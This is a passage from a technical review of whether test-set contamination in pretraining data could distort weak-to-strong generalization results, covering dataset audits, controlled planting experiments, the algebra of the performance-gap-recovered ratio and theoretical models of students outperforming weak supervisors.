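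The audits disagree about whether large models benefit more from contamination. Li and colleagues found that larger models tended to gain more from contaminated items, perhaps because they can memorise more. Singh and colleagues found the same in roughly half of their comparisons, but the reverse for Llama 1 on HellaSwag and PIQA, where the larger models scored so well on clean items that they had less to gain. Among the Llama 3 models, the gain barely varied with size on any of the five datasets. This matters for the PGR because a leak that helps only large models changes the ratio differently from one that also helps the small supervisor.

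### Paraphrases in the Olmo 3 corpus

These searches would all miss a reworded question unless the new wording was nearly the same. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* looked for such semantic duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers have published all of its training data. The researchers computed embeddings for all of the finetuning data and for a 1% sample of the pretraining text that kept the proportions of its sources. For two sets of programming problems, they then had a language model judge whether each of the closest matches was a true duplicate.

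Every test problem in MBPP, a set of beginners' programming problems, had at least one semantic duplicate among its 100 closest matches. So did 77.5% of the test problems in CodeForces, a set of competition problems, though only 28.4% had a semantic duplicate as their single closest match. The researchers expect that a search of the full corpus would find more. At least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a set of logic problems, had an exact duplicate, but in the data for a late stage of reinforcement learning rather than in the pretraining text. The researchers found nothing close to the problems in MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries generated from logical outlines.

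The researchers did not search for any dataset from the weak-to-strong suite, so the study is only indirect evidence about it. Still, the contrast between MBPP and MuSR is suggestive. Thousands of people have written programming exercises for beginners, and there are only so many simple tasks to choose from, whereas two people are unlikely to write the same artificial murder mystery. The simple science questions in SciQ and OpenBookQA are much more like the beginners' exercises. An embedding search would probably find paraphrases of many of them in any large corpus, but this is a guess that the published audits have not confirmed.

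Exercises as common as those in MBPP may be a normal part of learning to program, so a high rate of semantic duplication does not always make a test unfair. This argument is weaker for weak-to-strong experiments, where the concern is that the student has already learned the task from examples.

### The 22 datasets, one by one

Percentages in the table are shares of test or validation items. "Inputs" means the auditors searched for the question without its label. Elazar and colleagues searched four corpora, so a range gives the lowest and highest rates among the four. "Not audited" means none of the searches described above covered the dataset. The audits of GPT-3 and GLaM also covered ANLI R2, BoolQ, HellaSwag, MultiRC, OpenBookQA, PIQA and WiC.

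| Dataset | Task | What auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI R2 | Does a statement follow from a passage? | *GLaM*: 96.8% share a word sequence with the corpus |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | Dodge and colleagues, C4: 2.4% (inputs). Elazar and colleagues: 0 to 3.05% (inputs). Llama 3 corpus: 96%, gain about 4 points. *DataComp-LM*: high overlap, no gain |
| CoLA | Is a sentence grammatical? | Dodge and colleagues, C4: 14.4% (inputs) |
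| CosmosQA | Questions about everyday stories | Elazar and colleagues: 0% (inputs) |
| DREAM | Questions about dialogues | Not audited |
| ETHICS (four datasets) | Moral judgements | Not audited |
| HellaSwag | Which continuation is right? | Li and colleagues, Common Crawl: 12.4%, nearly all with the answer. Singh and colleagues, Llama 1 corpus: gain of 10 points or more for the largest model. Llama 3 corpus: 85%, gain about 15 points |
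| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | Elazar and colleagues: 0 to 0.14% (inputs) |
| MultiRC | Questions about a paragraph | Elazar and colleagues: 0% (inputs) |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | Llama 3 corpus: 21%, gain about 3 points |
| PAWS | Do two sentences mean the same? | Elazar and colleagues: 0.04 to 0.35% (inputs) |
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | Elazar and colleagues: 0.03 to 0.13% (inputs). Singh and colleagues, Llama 1 corpus: gain of 10 points or more for the largest model. Llama 3 corpus: 55%, gain about 8 points |
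| QuAIL | Reading comprehension | Not audited |
| QuaRTz | How one quantity affects another | Not audited |
| SciQ | School science | Not audited |
| Social IQa | Everyday social situations | Singh and colleagues: up to about 50%, no significant gain. Llama 3 corpus: 63%, gain about 2 points |
| SST-2 | Is a film-review sentence positive? | Dodge and colleagues, C4: 11.0% (inputs) |
| Twitter Sentiment | Is a tweet positive? | Not audited |
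| WiC | Does a word mean the same in two sentences? | Elazar and colleagues: 18.6 to 64.4% (inputs) |

Burns and colleagues suspected that SciQ had leaked, but it is one of the nine datasets that these audits did not search for, so no search has yet tested their suspicion. The most similar dataset with a result is OpenBookQA, where the overlap and the gain were both modest.

The evidence of leaked answers is strongest for HellaSwag and WiC. For most of the other datasets that researchers have searched for, exact copies of whole items are rare, and the high contamination rates come from rules that count fragments. PIQA's rate, for example, is about 0.1% if every field must occur word for word in one document, but 55% under Meta's rule. Neither figure measures how many PIQA questions a model has seen answered.

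### What OpenAI has published about GPT-4

OpenAI searched GPT-4's pretraining data for some tests. According to Singh and colleagues, it took three random 50-character strings from each test item and searched for them. They report contamination rates of 21 to 25% for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and DROP, a reading-comprehension test. The rates were between 0.6 and 3.4% for four other sets, including school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge. OpenAI also checked 34 academic and professional exams. Li and colleagues report that four exams had no contaminated questions and that more than 20% of the questions were contaminated in nine others.

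None of these tests is among the 22 language datasets. The low rate for the AI2 science questions is mildly reassuring about SciQ, but a search for 50-character strings would miss paraphrases. OpenAI has disclosed that the pretraining data included chess games, but has not published a search for any of the language datasets.

Leakage in GPT-4 therefore has to be inferred from other corpora. The GPT-4 corpus surely contains Wikipedia, film reviews, how-to articles and dictionaries, and so probably most of the source material for BoolQ, SST-2, HellaSwag and WiC. It is much less certain to contain uploaded copies of the datasets, since COPA was almost absent from one open corpus and fully present in another. OpenAI may also have filtered out copies, as it tried to do for GPT-3.

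The company could answer most of these questions with its own data. It would need to search the corpus for the test items of all 22 datasets, split each test set into flagged and clean items, and compute the PGR on each part. If the student recovered much more of the gap on the flagged items, copied answers would be a likely reason. If the two PGRs were close, copying would probably not explain the result. Anyone who repeats the weak-to-strong experiment with models like Olmo or Pythia, whose training data are public, could do the same calculation.

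## Experiments that plant test questions in training data

In an audit, the questions that a model has seen may be easier than the others. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting test questions in the training data. They choose the questions at random, so the planted and held-back questions are equally hard on average, and they know how many copies they planted. Some researchers also train a clean twin, a model with the same settings and nearly the same training text but without the planted questions. A clear difference in accuracy between the two models must then come from the planting.

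### Dose and model size

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) mixed questions from seven multiple-choice datasets, including four from the weak-to-strong suite (BoolQ, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa). They held out 10,000 questions and inserted the others, each with its correct answer, at random points in a corpus of educational web text. Each inserted question appeared 4, 12, 32 or 144 times, depending on its group. They then trained models from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio known as the Chinchilla rule after the DeepMind model that popularised it. The table gives the models' accuracy in percent.

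| Parameters | Held out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Four copies of the test questions added about 6 points for the smallest model and 16 for the two largest. A single copy of 10,000 questions makes up only about 0.003% of the 774-million-parameter model's training text, but Bordt and colleagues estimate that it could add as much as 3 points.

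The larger models in the table were also trained on more text. When models of every size were trained on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies added 5 points for the smallest model and 20 for the largest. This comparison is closer to the weak-to-strong experiment, where all the models used the same pretraining dataset. It suggests that a leak would help the strong student and the ceiling model more than the weak supervisor.

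The planted answers helped only with the planted questions. A heavily contaminated model scored 42.2% and a clean one 41.9% on 10,000 questions that neither had seen in training. Bordt and colleagues had first removed near-duplicate questions, which are common in these datasets, to make the test fair. Their aggressive filtering removed 29,756 of the 33,410 questions in Social IQa.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted text in the training data of larger models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and trained a matching version of each without the planted text. They used test sets including HellaSwag and PIQA, and randomly assigned each question to appear between 0 and 256 times. They trained the models on either 100 or 500 billion tokens. The models memorised a text better when the same number of copies appeared in the smaller corpus, so memorisation depends on the text's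 share of the corpus rather than the number of copies alone.

### How planted answers fade

More training on other text can undo the effect. Bordt and colleagues planted questions in the training data of a 124-million-parameter model during one early stretch, then continued with clean text. After one more Chinchilla amount (2.5 billion tokens), every number of repetitions they tested still raised accuracy. After five, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on questions it had never seen. When the clean text was instead the same 100 million tokens repeated, the advantage shrank at first but levelled off above zero.

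They repeated the test on a partly trained version of OLMo-7B, inserting four copies of each question into its training data. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average across four datasets. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, though about 2 points remained on HellaSwag and PIQA.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks all the model's parameters slightly at every step. What a model learned at step $t_1$ enters its parameters as a small change, and by step $t_2$ the fraction of that change still present is

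$$w = \prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2} (1-\gamma_i\lambda)$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the learning rate, or step size, at step $i$ and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. If $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.00001, for example, less than 1% of the change remains after 500,000 steps. From the published training settings, Bordt and colleagues calculate that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten what it read in the first 40% of its training. For the largest Llama 3 model they put the figure at 10%, assuming a typical value for the decay. An early text can still have influenced everything the model learned afterwards, so the formula alone doesn't prove forgetting, but in their experiments models forgot planted questions even faster than it predicts.

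This is reassuring about a test file that a web crawl picked up once or twice, but less so about material that recurs throughout training. In the same experiments, questions whose copies were spread evenly through training had larger gains than any others, including those concentrated near the end. The facts behind SciQ's school science questions probably recur in this way. OpenAI has not published how much text per parameter its GPT-4 models were trained on, so nobody outside the company can tell how much they would have forgotten.

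### Planting whole solutions

In multiple-choice tests, a faint memory may be enough for a model to pick the right option. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, studied a test where the model must write out the answer. They added the 5,000 test problems of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to the training data with their full solutions. They trained each model on a different number of copies of the whole test set, from 0 to 3,162, and kept the total amount of training text the same. The models were small, with 34 to 344 million parameters.

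Accuracy stayed near that of a clean model up to about 10 copies and jumped almost to the maximum at around 100. A hundred copies come to 140 million tokens, which is 2% of the largest model's training text and a fifth of the smallest's. No accidental leak would be that large. On reworded problems and problems with changed numbers, the models scored between 0 and 0.04%, however many copies were planted. This is good evidence of rote memorization, but clean models of this size can't solve MATH problems either, so it is weak evidence of whether a more capable model would learn some mathematics from the planted solutions.

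Small doses did lower the loss, a measure of how unlikely the model finds the correct solution. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the loss of clean models of different sizes to estimate the lowest loss that any amount of computation could reach. Almost every model that had seen even one copy of the test set was below that level. The exact level is doubtful because the estimate extrapolates a long way from very small models, but one copy still changed what the model had stored, well before the change showed in its answers.

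Extra training on new text diluted the effect here too. It lowered the loss on the test problems for clean models but raised it for heavily contaminated ones. The number of copies at which extra training began to raise the loss fell from 32 for the 34-million-parameter model to one for the 93-million-parameter model.

### Finetuning a model that has seen the test

These results describe models straight out of pretraining, but a strong student's score depends on what memory survives finetuning.

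Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, were the first to measure this in a controlled way. They pretrained BERT, an older language model trained to fill in blanked-out words, on Wikipedia and labelled examples from three classification datasets, including SST-2, the film-review task in the weak-to-strong suite. They put half of the test items, with their labels, into the pretraining text. Before finetuning, they measured how much better the model filled in a blanked-out label for these planted items than for new ones, and called the difference memorization. They then finetuned the model on correctly labelled training examples, measured how much more accurate it was on the planted items than on the new ones, and called that difference exploitation.

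With 200 copies in a corpus of 60 million tokens, memorization of SST-5, a version of the film-review task with five grades, reached 60 points and exploitation almost 40. But memorization did not always lead to exploitation. The smaller of the two BERT models, when trained on 600 million tokens of Wikipedia, still showed 15 points of memorization on SST-5 but less than one point of exploitation. In the larger BERT, exploitation instead grew with more clean text, to between 2 and 4 points.

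Their most curious result is that planting the items in the first third of pretraining gave the highest exploitation, up to 17 points, which was more than the memorization they had measured before finetuning. So the model had stored labels that it did not output when prompted directly, and finetuning made it output them. This conflicts with Bordt and colleagues, who found that the earliest questions had the least effect. The learning rate explains some of the difference, because BERT's falls during pretraining, so late examples change the model less. The timing result may not hold for current models, whose pretraining corpora are thousands of times larger.

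Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, found something similar in newer models. They pretrained open models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on another 25 billion tokens, once with five copies of two test sets near the start and once without. The test sets were GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, and MBPP, a set of programming problems. The contaminated models' scores jumped after they trained on the test questions, then fell almost to the level of the uncontaminated models as training continued. The researchers then finetuned both versions on the ordinary training questions, which contained no test items, and the gap reopened. It exceeded 2 points in nearly every case and reached 4 in one. Reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers also reopened the gap.

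After finetuning, the contaminated models outperformed their twins only on the planted test sets. After reinforcement learning, they also did somewhat better on related tests whose questions had not been planted, perhaps because the extra examples had taught them a little maths and programming.

The reopened gap is small enough to need caution. If two models each solve about half of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, their scores can differ by nearly 4 points by chance (the 95% margin, if the scores are independent). The researchers' error bars also don't cover variation between training runs. The main reason to believe the result is that the gap was in the same direction for almost all the models and for both tasks.

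*Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2025) reports the opposite for programming tasks. Smaller code models contaminated during pretraining had no significant advantage on the test after finetuning, and the paper concludes that finetuning such models is a safe way to deal with contamination. An effect of 2 to 4 points would be easy to miss, so these results may conflict less with Kocyigit and Yildirim's than they seem to.

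Schaeffer and colleagues also finetuned their contaminated models on the MATH training problems. For models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test set, finetuning lowered the loss on the test problems. At 10 copies it made no difference, and above that it raised the loss. The models appear to have been learning to solve new problems while losing the solutions they had memorised. On problems with changed numbers, finetuning lowered the loss in 14 of 17 conditions.

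The improvement at low doses doesn't show that memory returned, because clean models improved too. Kocyigit and Yildirim asked a different question: whether a contaminated model is still ahead of its clean twin after both have been finetuned. A model can remain ahead even if it loses some of its memorised solutions in finetuning. Neither experiment tested finetuning after as much clean training as Bordt and colleagues needed for complete forgetting. That was a further five times the amount of text the Chinchilla rule recommends, while Kocyigit and Yildirim's models had been trained on 0.3 to 2.3 times the recommended amount when finetuning began.

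### Exact copies against reworded questions

Apart from the rewording check on MATH, all these experiments planted exact copies. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* found many reworded test questions in Olmo 3's training data and also tested how training on such questions affects accuracy. The researchers finetuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on one half of a benchmark, using either the original questions or reworded versions, with worked solutions by a stronger model, and then tested it on both halves. The table gives accuracy in percent on MuSR's murder mysteries, ZebraLogic's logic puzzles and MBPP's programming problems. The ranges cover several methods of rewording.

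| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies: seen half | Exact copies: unseen half | Reworded: seen half | Reworded: unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 85.7 to 87.5 | 86.0 to 87.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 28.0 to 39.2 | 28.4 to 36.8 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

On MBPP, exact copies mostly taught the model the answers to those questions. On MuSR, rewording made no difference, and the model improved just as much on mysteries it had never seen, so it must have learned how to solve this kind of mystery or how to lay out a solution. The skill was narrow, since accuracy on another set of detective puzzles barely changed.

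In the MuSR experiment, training on the benchmark raised accuracy by 21 points. An auditor who flagged the half that the model had seen would find that accuracy on the remaining questions was only 0.3 points lower than on the whole test, so contamination would look harmless. Comparing the PGR on flagged and clean items of a weak-to-strong dataset would have the same problem. It can detect memorised items, but not a student that has learned the task from examples of the same kind.

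The researchers also tried a dose closer to what their screening had found. Of 10,000 finetuning examples, 500 were reworded versions of half of the MuSR mysteries. Olmo 3 then scored 66.4% on that half, while a twin finetuned only on clean examples scored 50.0% on the whole test. For Qwen3, another open model, the figures were 65.6% and 53.6%. On the other half of the mysteries, Olmo 3 scored 4.4 points above its twin and Qwen3 scored 1.6 points below. With only 125 mysteries in each half, differences that small could be chance. At realistic doses, then, there is much stronger evidence of a benefit on questions that had reworded versions in the data than on new questions of the same type. In all these runs, though, the questions were in the finetuning data, where they have far more influence than in the middle of a pretraining corpus.

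### The step these experiments leave out

None of these researchers used a weak supervisor. They finetuned on correct answers or on solutions from a more capable model, so their finetuned models are equivalent to the strong ceiling. The results show that answers from pretraining can survive finetuning and raise the ceiling, sometimes even when researchers can no longer detect them by testing the model directly. The experiments don't show whether a student trained on faulty labels would recover the same answers.

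Either outcome is plausible. A weak supervisor's labels are mostly right, and finetuning on them might teach the model which stored answers to use, as correct labels did for BERT. Reinforcement learning with random rewards can also bring out memorised answers, so correct feedback may not be necessary. But if the pretraining text contained the training questions as well, as it did for BERT, the supervisor's wrong labels would contradict the student's memorised answers. That could teach the student to rely less on them.

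A researcher could test this directly with the models that Wei and colleagues released, by training the 8-billion-parameter model on the 1-billion-parameter model's weak labels for HellaSwag or PIQA. The researcher could then compute the PGR separately for test questions planted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 times, and use the clean twins to measure the PGR without any planted answers.

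## Mathematical analysis of leakage and recovered performance

The planting experiments showed that leaked answers can raise the strong ceiling. The ceiling is in the denominator of the PGR, so a leak that helped only the ceiling model would make weak supervision look worse than it is. Whether the PGR goes up or down depends on how much the leak helps the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model.

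### When leaked answers raise the PGR

Let $w$, $s$ and $c$ be the accuracies of the supervisor, student and ceiling model on a test with no leaked answers, and let $P$ be the resulting PGR. Now suppose that leaked answers add $x$ points to the student's score, $y$ points to the ceiling and nothing to the supervisor's score. The measured ratio becomes

$$\text{PGR}' = \frac{(s-w)+x}{(c-w)+y}$$

The leak widens the gap by $y$ points, and the student recovers $x$ of them. The ratio rises only if the student recovers a larger share of these new points than of the original ones, so $x/y$ must exceed $P$.

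If the supervisor has read the answers too and gains $z$ points, the same algebra gives a more general condition (as long as the ceiling stays above the supervisor):

$$x > P\,y + (1-P)\,z$$

The student's gain has to exceed a weighted average of the other two gains. The table shows some cases, starting from a PGR of 0.50.

| Points added by the leak | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
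| None | 60 | 70 | 80 | 0.50 |
| 10 to student and ceiling | 60 | 80 | 90 | 0.67 |
| 2 to student, 10 to ceiling | 60 | 72 | 90 | 0.40 |
| 10 to all three | 70 | 80 | 90 | 0.50 |

Leakage therefore inflates the PGR when the supervisor remembers much less than the student and the weak labels bring out much of what the student remembers. If the weak labels bring out only 2 of the 10 points, leakage lowers the PGR.

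The supervisor probably remembers less, as the planting experiment by Bordt and colleagues suggests. They measured gains of 5 points for their smallest model and 20 for their largest. If the leak adds 5 points to the supervisor's score and 20 to the ceiling's, and the original PGR is 0.5, the PGR rises only if the student gains more than 12.5 points from the leak.

Leakage inflates a low PGR more than a high one. A student that recovers 2 points of a 20-point gap has a PGR of 0.1, and a leak worth 5 points to both student and ceiling raises it to 0.28. The same leak raises a PGR of 0.8 only to 0.84. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, the PGR was lowest on chat preferences, but the labels for that task were private and are unlikely to have been on the web.

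### How far copied questions could move it

The share of leaked questions limits the damage. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the test questions leaked and these are no easier than the rest. In the worst case, the student and the ceiling model get all the leaked questions right and the supervisor remembers none of them. Memorization only helps on questions that a model would otherwise get wrong, so the student gains $f(1-s)$ and the ceiling gains $f(1-c)$, with accuracies written as fractions. The table applies this to the shares that auditors found when they searched open corpora for whole questions, again assuming scores of 60, 70 and 80 without the leak.

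| Dataset | Questions found | Highest possible PGR, if the true value is 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA, MC-TACO, MultiRC, PAWS, PIQA | under 0.5% | 0.50 |
| BoolQ | up to 3% | 0.53 |
| HellaSwag | 12% | 0.61 |
| WiC | 19 to 64% | 0.66 to 0.89 |

Copied questions could badly distort the result for WiC if the text around the sentences gives away the answers, but they could hardly affect most of the other datasets. These limits don't cover paraphrased questions. If the supervisor has memorized the leaked questions as well as the other two models have, all three scores close the same fraction of their gap to 100%, and the PGR stays the same, as it does with random label errors.

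### A wrong measurement and a result that does not transfer

The leakage objection can mean that the measured PGR is wrong, because the student would have recovered less of the gap on questions it had not seen. It can also mean that the PGR is right but will not carry over to tasks that people have never done well in writing. People often conflate these claims, but they require different evidence.

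Researchers can check whether the measurement is wrong by writing new questions of the same kind and computing the PGR again. Burns and colleagues were mainly worried about transfer, which this check does not test. Suppose a student recovers half of the gap on newly written science questions, so the PGR of 0.5 is correct. If it did so because it had read many explained science questions, researchers can infer little from the result about a task with no explained examples.

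Either claim can be true without the other. In the example where leakage lowers the PGR from 0.50 to 0.40, the measured value is too low, but even 0.40 could be too optimistic for a superhuman task. Removing contaminated test items would correct the measurement without making the result any more likely to transfer to such a task. Transfer depends on whether the student needs to have learned the answers to such questions in pretraining or only a good general grasp of the subject. Several mathematical models of weak-to-strong generalization are relevant to this question.

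### The gain and the misfit

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, start from a student whose pretraining has given it a fixed representation, meaning a way of turning each input into a list of features. Finetuning only decides how to combine these features into an answer. The student chooses the combination that comes closest to the weak labels, measured by the average squared difference. If some combination of its features gives the correct answers exactly, then

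$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit}$$

where the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's. The student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it fails to copy it.

The geometric proof treats each function the student could learn as a point in a region. This region contains the true function but usually not the supervisor's. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest the supervisor. If the region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, the lines from this nearest point to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each. The region is convex if finetuning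 changes only the last linear layer of a network.

A small example shows what this implies for leakage. Suppose the correct answers are +1 or −1, the weak labels are right 70% of the time, and the errors are random. The student has a single feature $R$, which always equals the correct answer. The best fit to the weak labels is $0.4R$, because $R$ agrees with the weak label on 70% of questions and disagrees on 30%. The supervisor's squared error is 1.2, the misfit is 0.84, and the student's squared error is their difference, 0.36. Since $0.4R$ always has the right sign, the student gets every question right and the PGR is 1.

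The calculation doesn't depend on how $R$ comes to equal the correct answer. The student could have memorised an answer key, or it could understand chemistry well enough to work out each answer. In both cases, the weak labels show the student that $R$ is the feature to use, and the misfit is the same, so a researcher can't use the misfit to tell memory from understanding.

If the student also had a feature that reproduced the supervisor's predictions, it would fit the weak labels perfectly with that feature alone. The misfit would be zero, and the student would be no better than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues tested this imitation problem by writing the weak label into the prompt.

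Kocyigit and Yildirim planted only test questions, and finetuning on other questions still brought out some of the advantage. The example is too simple to explain this. If $R$ is a memory of specific questions and none of the training questions is among them, $R$ is zero throughout finetuning, so the weak labels can't teach the student to use it.

The theorem applies under narrower conditions than the experiments it is meant to explain. It concerns squared error rather than accuracy, and it assumes a student that has unlimited data and fits the weak labels as well as it can. A second theorem allows for limited data and for a student that can only approximate the truth, but it adds error terms. Charikar and colleagues report that the gain closely followed the misfit in their experiments on synthetic and real data. When data were scarce, a less expressive model sometimes learned the better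 representation, and they argue that it should then count as the strong model.

### A hard skill that the supervisor lacks

In most of these theories, finetuning adjusts only a last layer on top of frozen features. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a case where finetuning also changes the features, and point out that Burns and colleagues got much larger gains when the features changed.

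In their model, the correct answer is the sum of an easy part and a hard part, each depending on one direction in the space of inputs:

$$y = \sigma_e(x\cdot\beta_e) + \sigma_h(x\cdot\beta_h)$$

The running example is a conversation in an unfamiliar language. Vocabulary and grammar, which correspond to $\beta_e$, are easy to learn but specific to the language. Logical reasoning, which corresponds to $\beta_h$, is hard to learn but useful everywhere. The supervisor starts from random weights, trains on correct answers for one step, and learns the easy direction but not the hard one. The student has already learned the hard direction in pretraining, so after one step on the supervisor's labels, its weights align with both directions.

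So the supervisor teaches the student the part specific to the task, and the student brings the rest from pretraining. The theorem proves only this alignment, not that the student makes fewer errors. Moniri and Hassani note that too much training on the weak labels can make the student forget the hard direction. They also assume that pretraining on a variety of related tasks supplied the hard direction, without modelling how. Pretraining could have included answers, as long as they were answers to other tasks.

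They get a more exact result for a simpler, linear student that pretraining has biased towards a direction with correlation $\zeta$ to the true one. This bias lowers the student's error by an amount proportional to $\zeta^2$. If the bias is well aligned, the student can beat even a supervisor with the best possible training settings. Pretraining helps here by making the student learn more readily in one direction, without giving it any particular answers.

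### Pretraining as a starting point

Yao and colleagues model the pretraining stage. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers that vary more along one direction, $v$, than along any other. The correct answer is $f(v_*\cdot x)$, where $v_*$ is the direction that matters for the task and $f$ is a fixed curve. The alignment between the two directions is $\rho = |v\cdot v_*|$, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. The supervisor uses the same curve with a direction that is only partly right.

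The student pretrains on inputs without answers. Yao and colleagues represent this stage by principal component analysis, which finds the line along which the data vary most. The method doesn't determine which direction along the line is positive, so the student uses the sign that agrees better with the weak labels. It then trains on those labels, one new example at a time.

Their theorem says that if pretraining puts the student close enough to $v_*$, training on the weak labels keeps it there and moves it towards a fixed error floor. With $w_T$ for the student's direction after $T$ steps, the expected squared distance to the truth satisfies

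$$\mathbb{E}\,\|w_T - v_*\|^2 \;\le\; k\,(2-2\tau) + (1-k)\left(\frac{7\delta G}{\mu} + \frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}\right) + \text{a term that vanishes for large } d$$

where $k = (1-\delta\mu/d)^T$ shrinks as training goes on. Here $\tau$ is the alignment that the student needs at the start, and $2-2\tau$ is the corresponding squared distance. The second bracket is the floor. It depends on the step size $\delta$, on the noise in single examples ($G$), on how steeply the loss curves around the truth ($\mu$), and on the bias that the supervisor's mistakes introduce ($\phi$).

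The theorem needs four further conditions:

- The direction $v$ must stand out clearly enough for pretraining to find it.
- The alignment $\rho$ must be somewhat greater than $\tau$.
- The supervisor's bias must be small compared with $\mu$.
- The step size must be small.

The guaranteed region around the truth is small, with a radius between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees for the three curves that Yao and colleagues worked out, though in simulations it extended to about 50 degrees. The theorem also bounds the student's error without comparing it with the supervisor's, so it guarantees that the student is closer to the truth only when the supervisor's distance from the truth exceeds the bound.

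Without pretraining, the student starts in a random direction, which in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to $v_*$. Yao and colleagues adapt an earlier result to show that it then learns essentially nothing, even from correct labels. The ceiling would lie below the supervisor, making the PGR meaningless. But they assume that $f$ has no linear or quadratic trend, which makes the task hard, and that the number of examples grows only in proportion to $d$. Together these assumptions rule out learning the task from scratch, so the proof shows only that pretraining is necessary for hard tasks with limited data.

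Their simulations help check how much the student had already learned before training on weak labels. In one, the supervisor had an alignment of 0.5 with the truth, and students began at 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 0.9. Students that began at 0.7 or above beat the supervisor, and the one at 0.1 never did. By this measure, though, the students at 0.7 and 0.9 were already ahead of the supervisor before finetuning. Another simulation gives better evidence that the weak labels contribute something, because a student that started out worse than its supervisor ended up better, given a suitable step size.

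### Checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo

To test the theory on language models, Yao and colleagues used 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B as students. The supervisors were 1-billion-parameter models from the same families. One task was to predict which of two chatbot replies is more helpful, and the other was to predict which is more harmless. Each stage used 4,000 examples, and the researchers repeated each run with five random seeds.

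About the first 15 Pythia checkpoints failed to beat the supervisor. Accuracy then rose quickly and levelled off with some fluctuation. The supervisor's score stays fixed while the student's pretraining progresses, so the "strong" student was probably the less capable model at the start, which would explain the early failures.

The researchers also fitted a linear probe to each checkpoint. The probe is a simple classifier that predicts the correct label from the model's internal features, and its accuracy measures how readily the model represents the concept. Over the first 50 checkpoints, the probe's accuracy accounted for between 44% and 90% of the variation in the student's accuracy, depending on the model and task, while the model's pretraining loss accounted for 26% to 45%. The probe was the better predictor in three of the four comparisons, and the two were about equal for OLMo on helpfulness.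 However, a probe trained on correct labels is nearly the same as a strong ceiling, so the correlation mainly shows that the student and the ceiling improve together, not that the PGR rises.

Copied answers can't explain the Pythia results, because Pythia was trained on the Pile, which dates from 2020, and both preference datasets date from 2022. The Pile certainly contains a great deal of text about what people find helpful or offensive, but not these labels. OLMo's training text is more recent, so the same argument doesn't apply to it.

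### Students without pretraining

Other proofs show a student beating its supervisor without any pretraining. Several concern random-feature networks, which have two layers, the first random and never trained. Networks with more random features are wider and count as stronger. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that for certain simple targets the student's error scales as the square of the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error falls to a tenth, the student's falls to a hundredth. This matches the best rate allowed by an earlier proof by Medvedev and colleagues. For other targets and stopping times, the improvement is smaller or disappears.

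In the earlier proof, the improvement comes from stopping early. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) explains that limited training time suppresses the supervisor's errors before the student has fully absorbed them. The paper's own result shows that the student can improve without stopping early, or even being stronger than its supervisor. In its setting, both models are linear, with the same number of parameters and the same training rule, and the student trains until it fits the weak labels perfectly.

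The student beats its supervisor if the number of weak labels is in an intermediate range. With fewer labels than parameters, the student can't copy the supervisor completely, and what it misses may be mostly noise. If there are too few labels, it also misses the signal, and if there are too many, it copies the noise. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language models in which adding more teacher-labelled examples also eventually removed the student's advantage.

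Moniri and Hassani found a related effect in ridge regression, a form of linear regression with a penalty on large weights. A supervisor whose penalty is too small fits noise in its training data, and a student with a suitable penalty can correct some of the resulting error. If the supervisor's penalty is at or above the best value, the student can't outperform the supervisor this way.

Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, describe a student that learns something its supervisor can't represent. Their inputs resemble images made of patches. A picture of a dog may show a face, which is an easy signal, a tail, which is a hard one, or both. The supervisor is a linear network, and on pictures with only hard signals it can do no better than chance, however well trained. The student is a nonlinear network with random starting weights. When a picture shows both a face and a tail,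 the supervisor usually labels it correctly because of the face, and the student can learn from that label that tails also mean "dog". With enough such pictures, the student can reach a test error near zero. When data was plentiful, training the student until it reproduced all the weak labels brought its error back close to the supervisor's.

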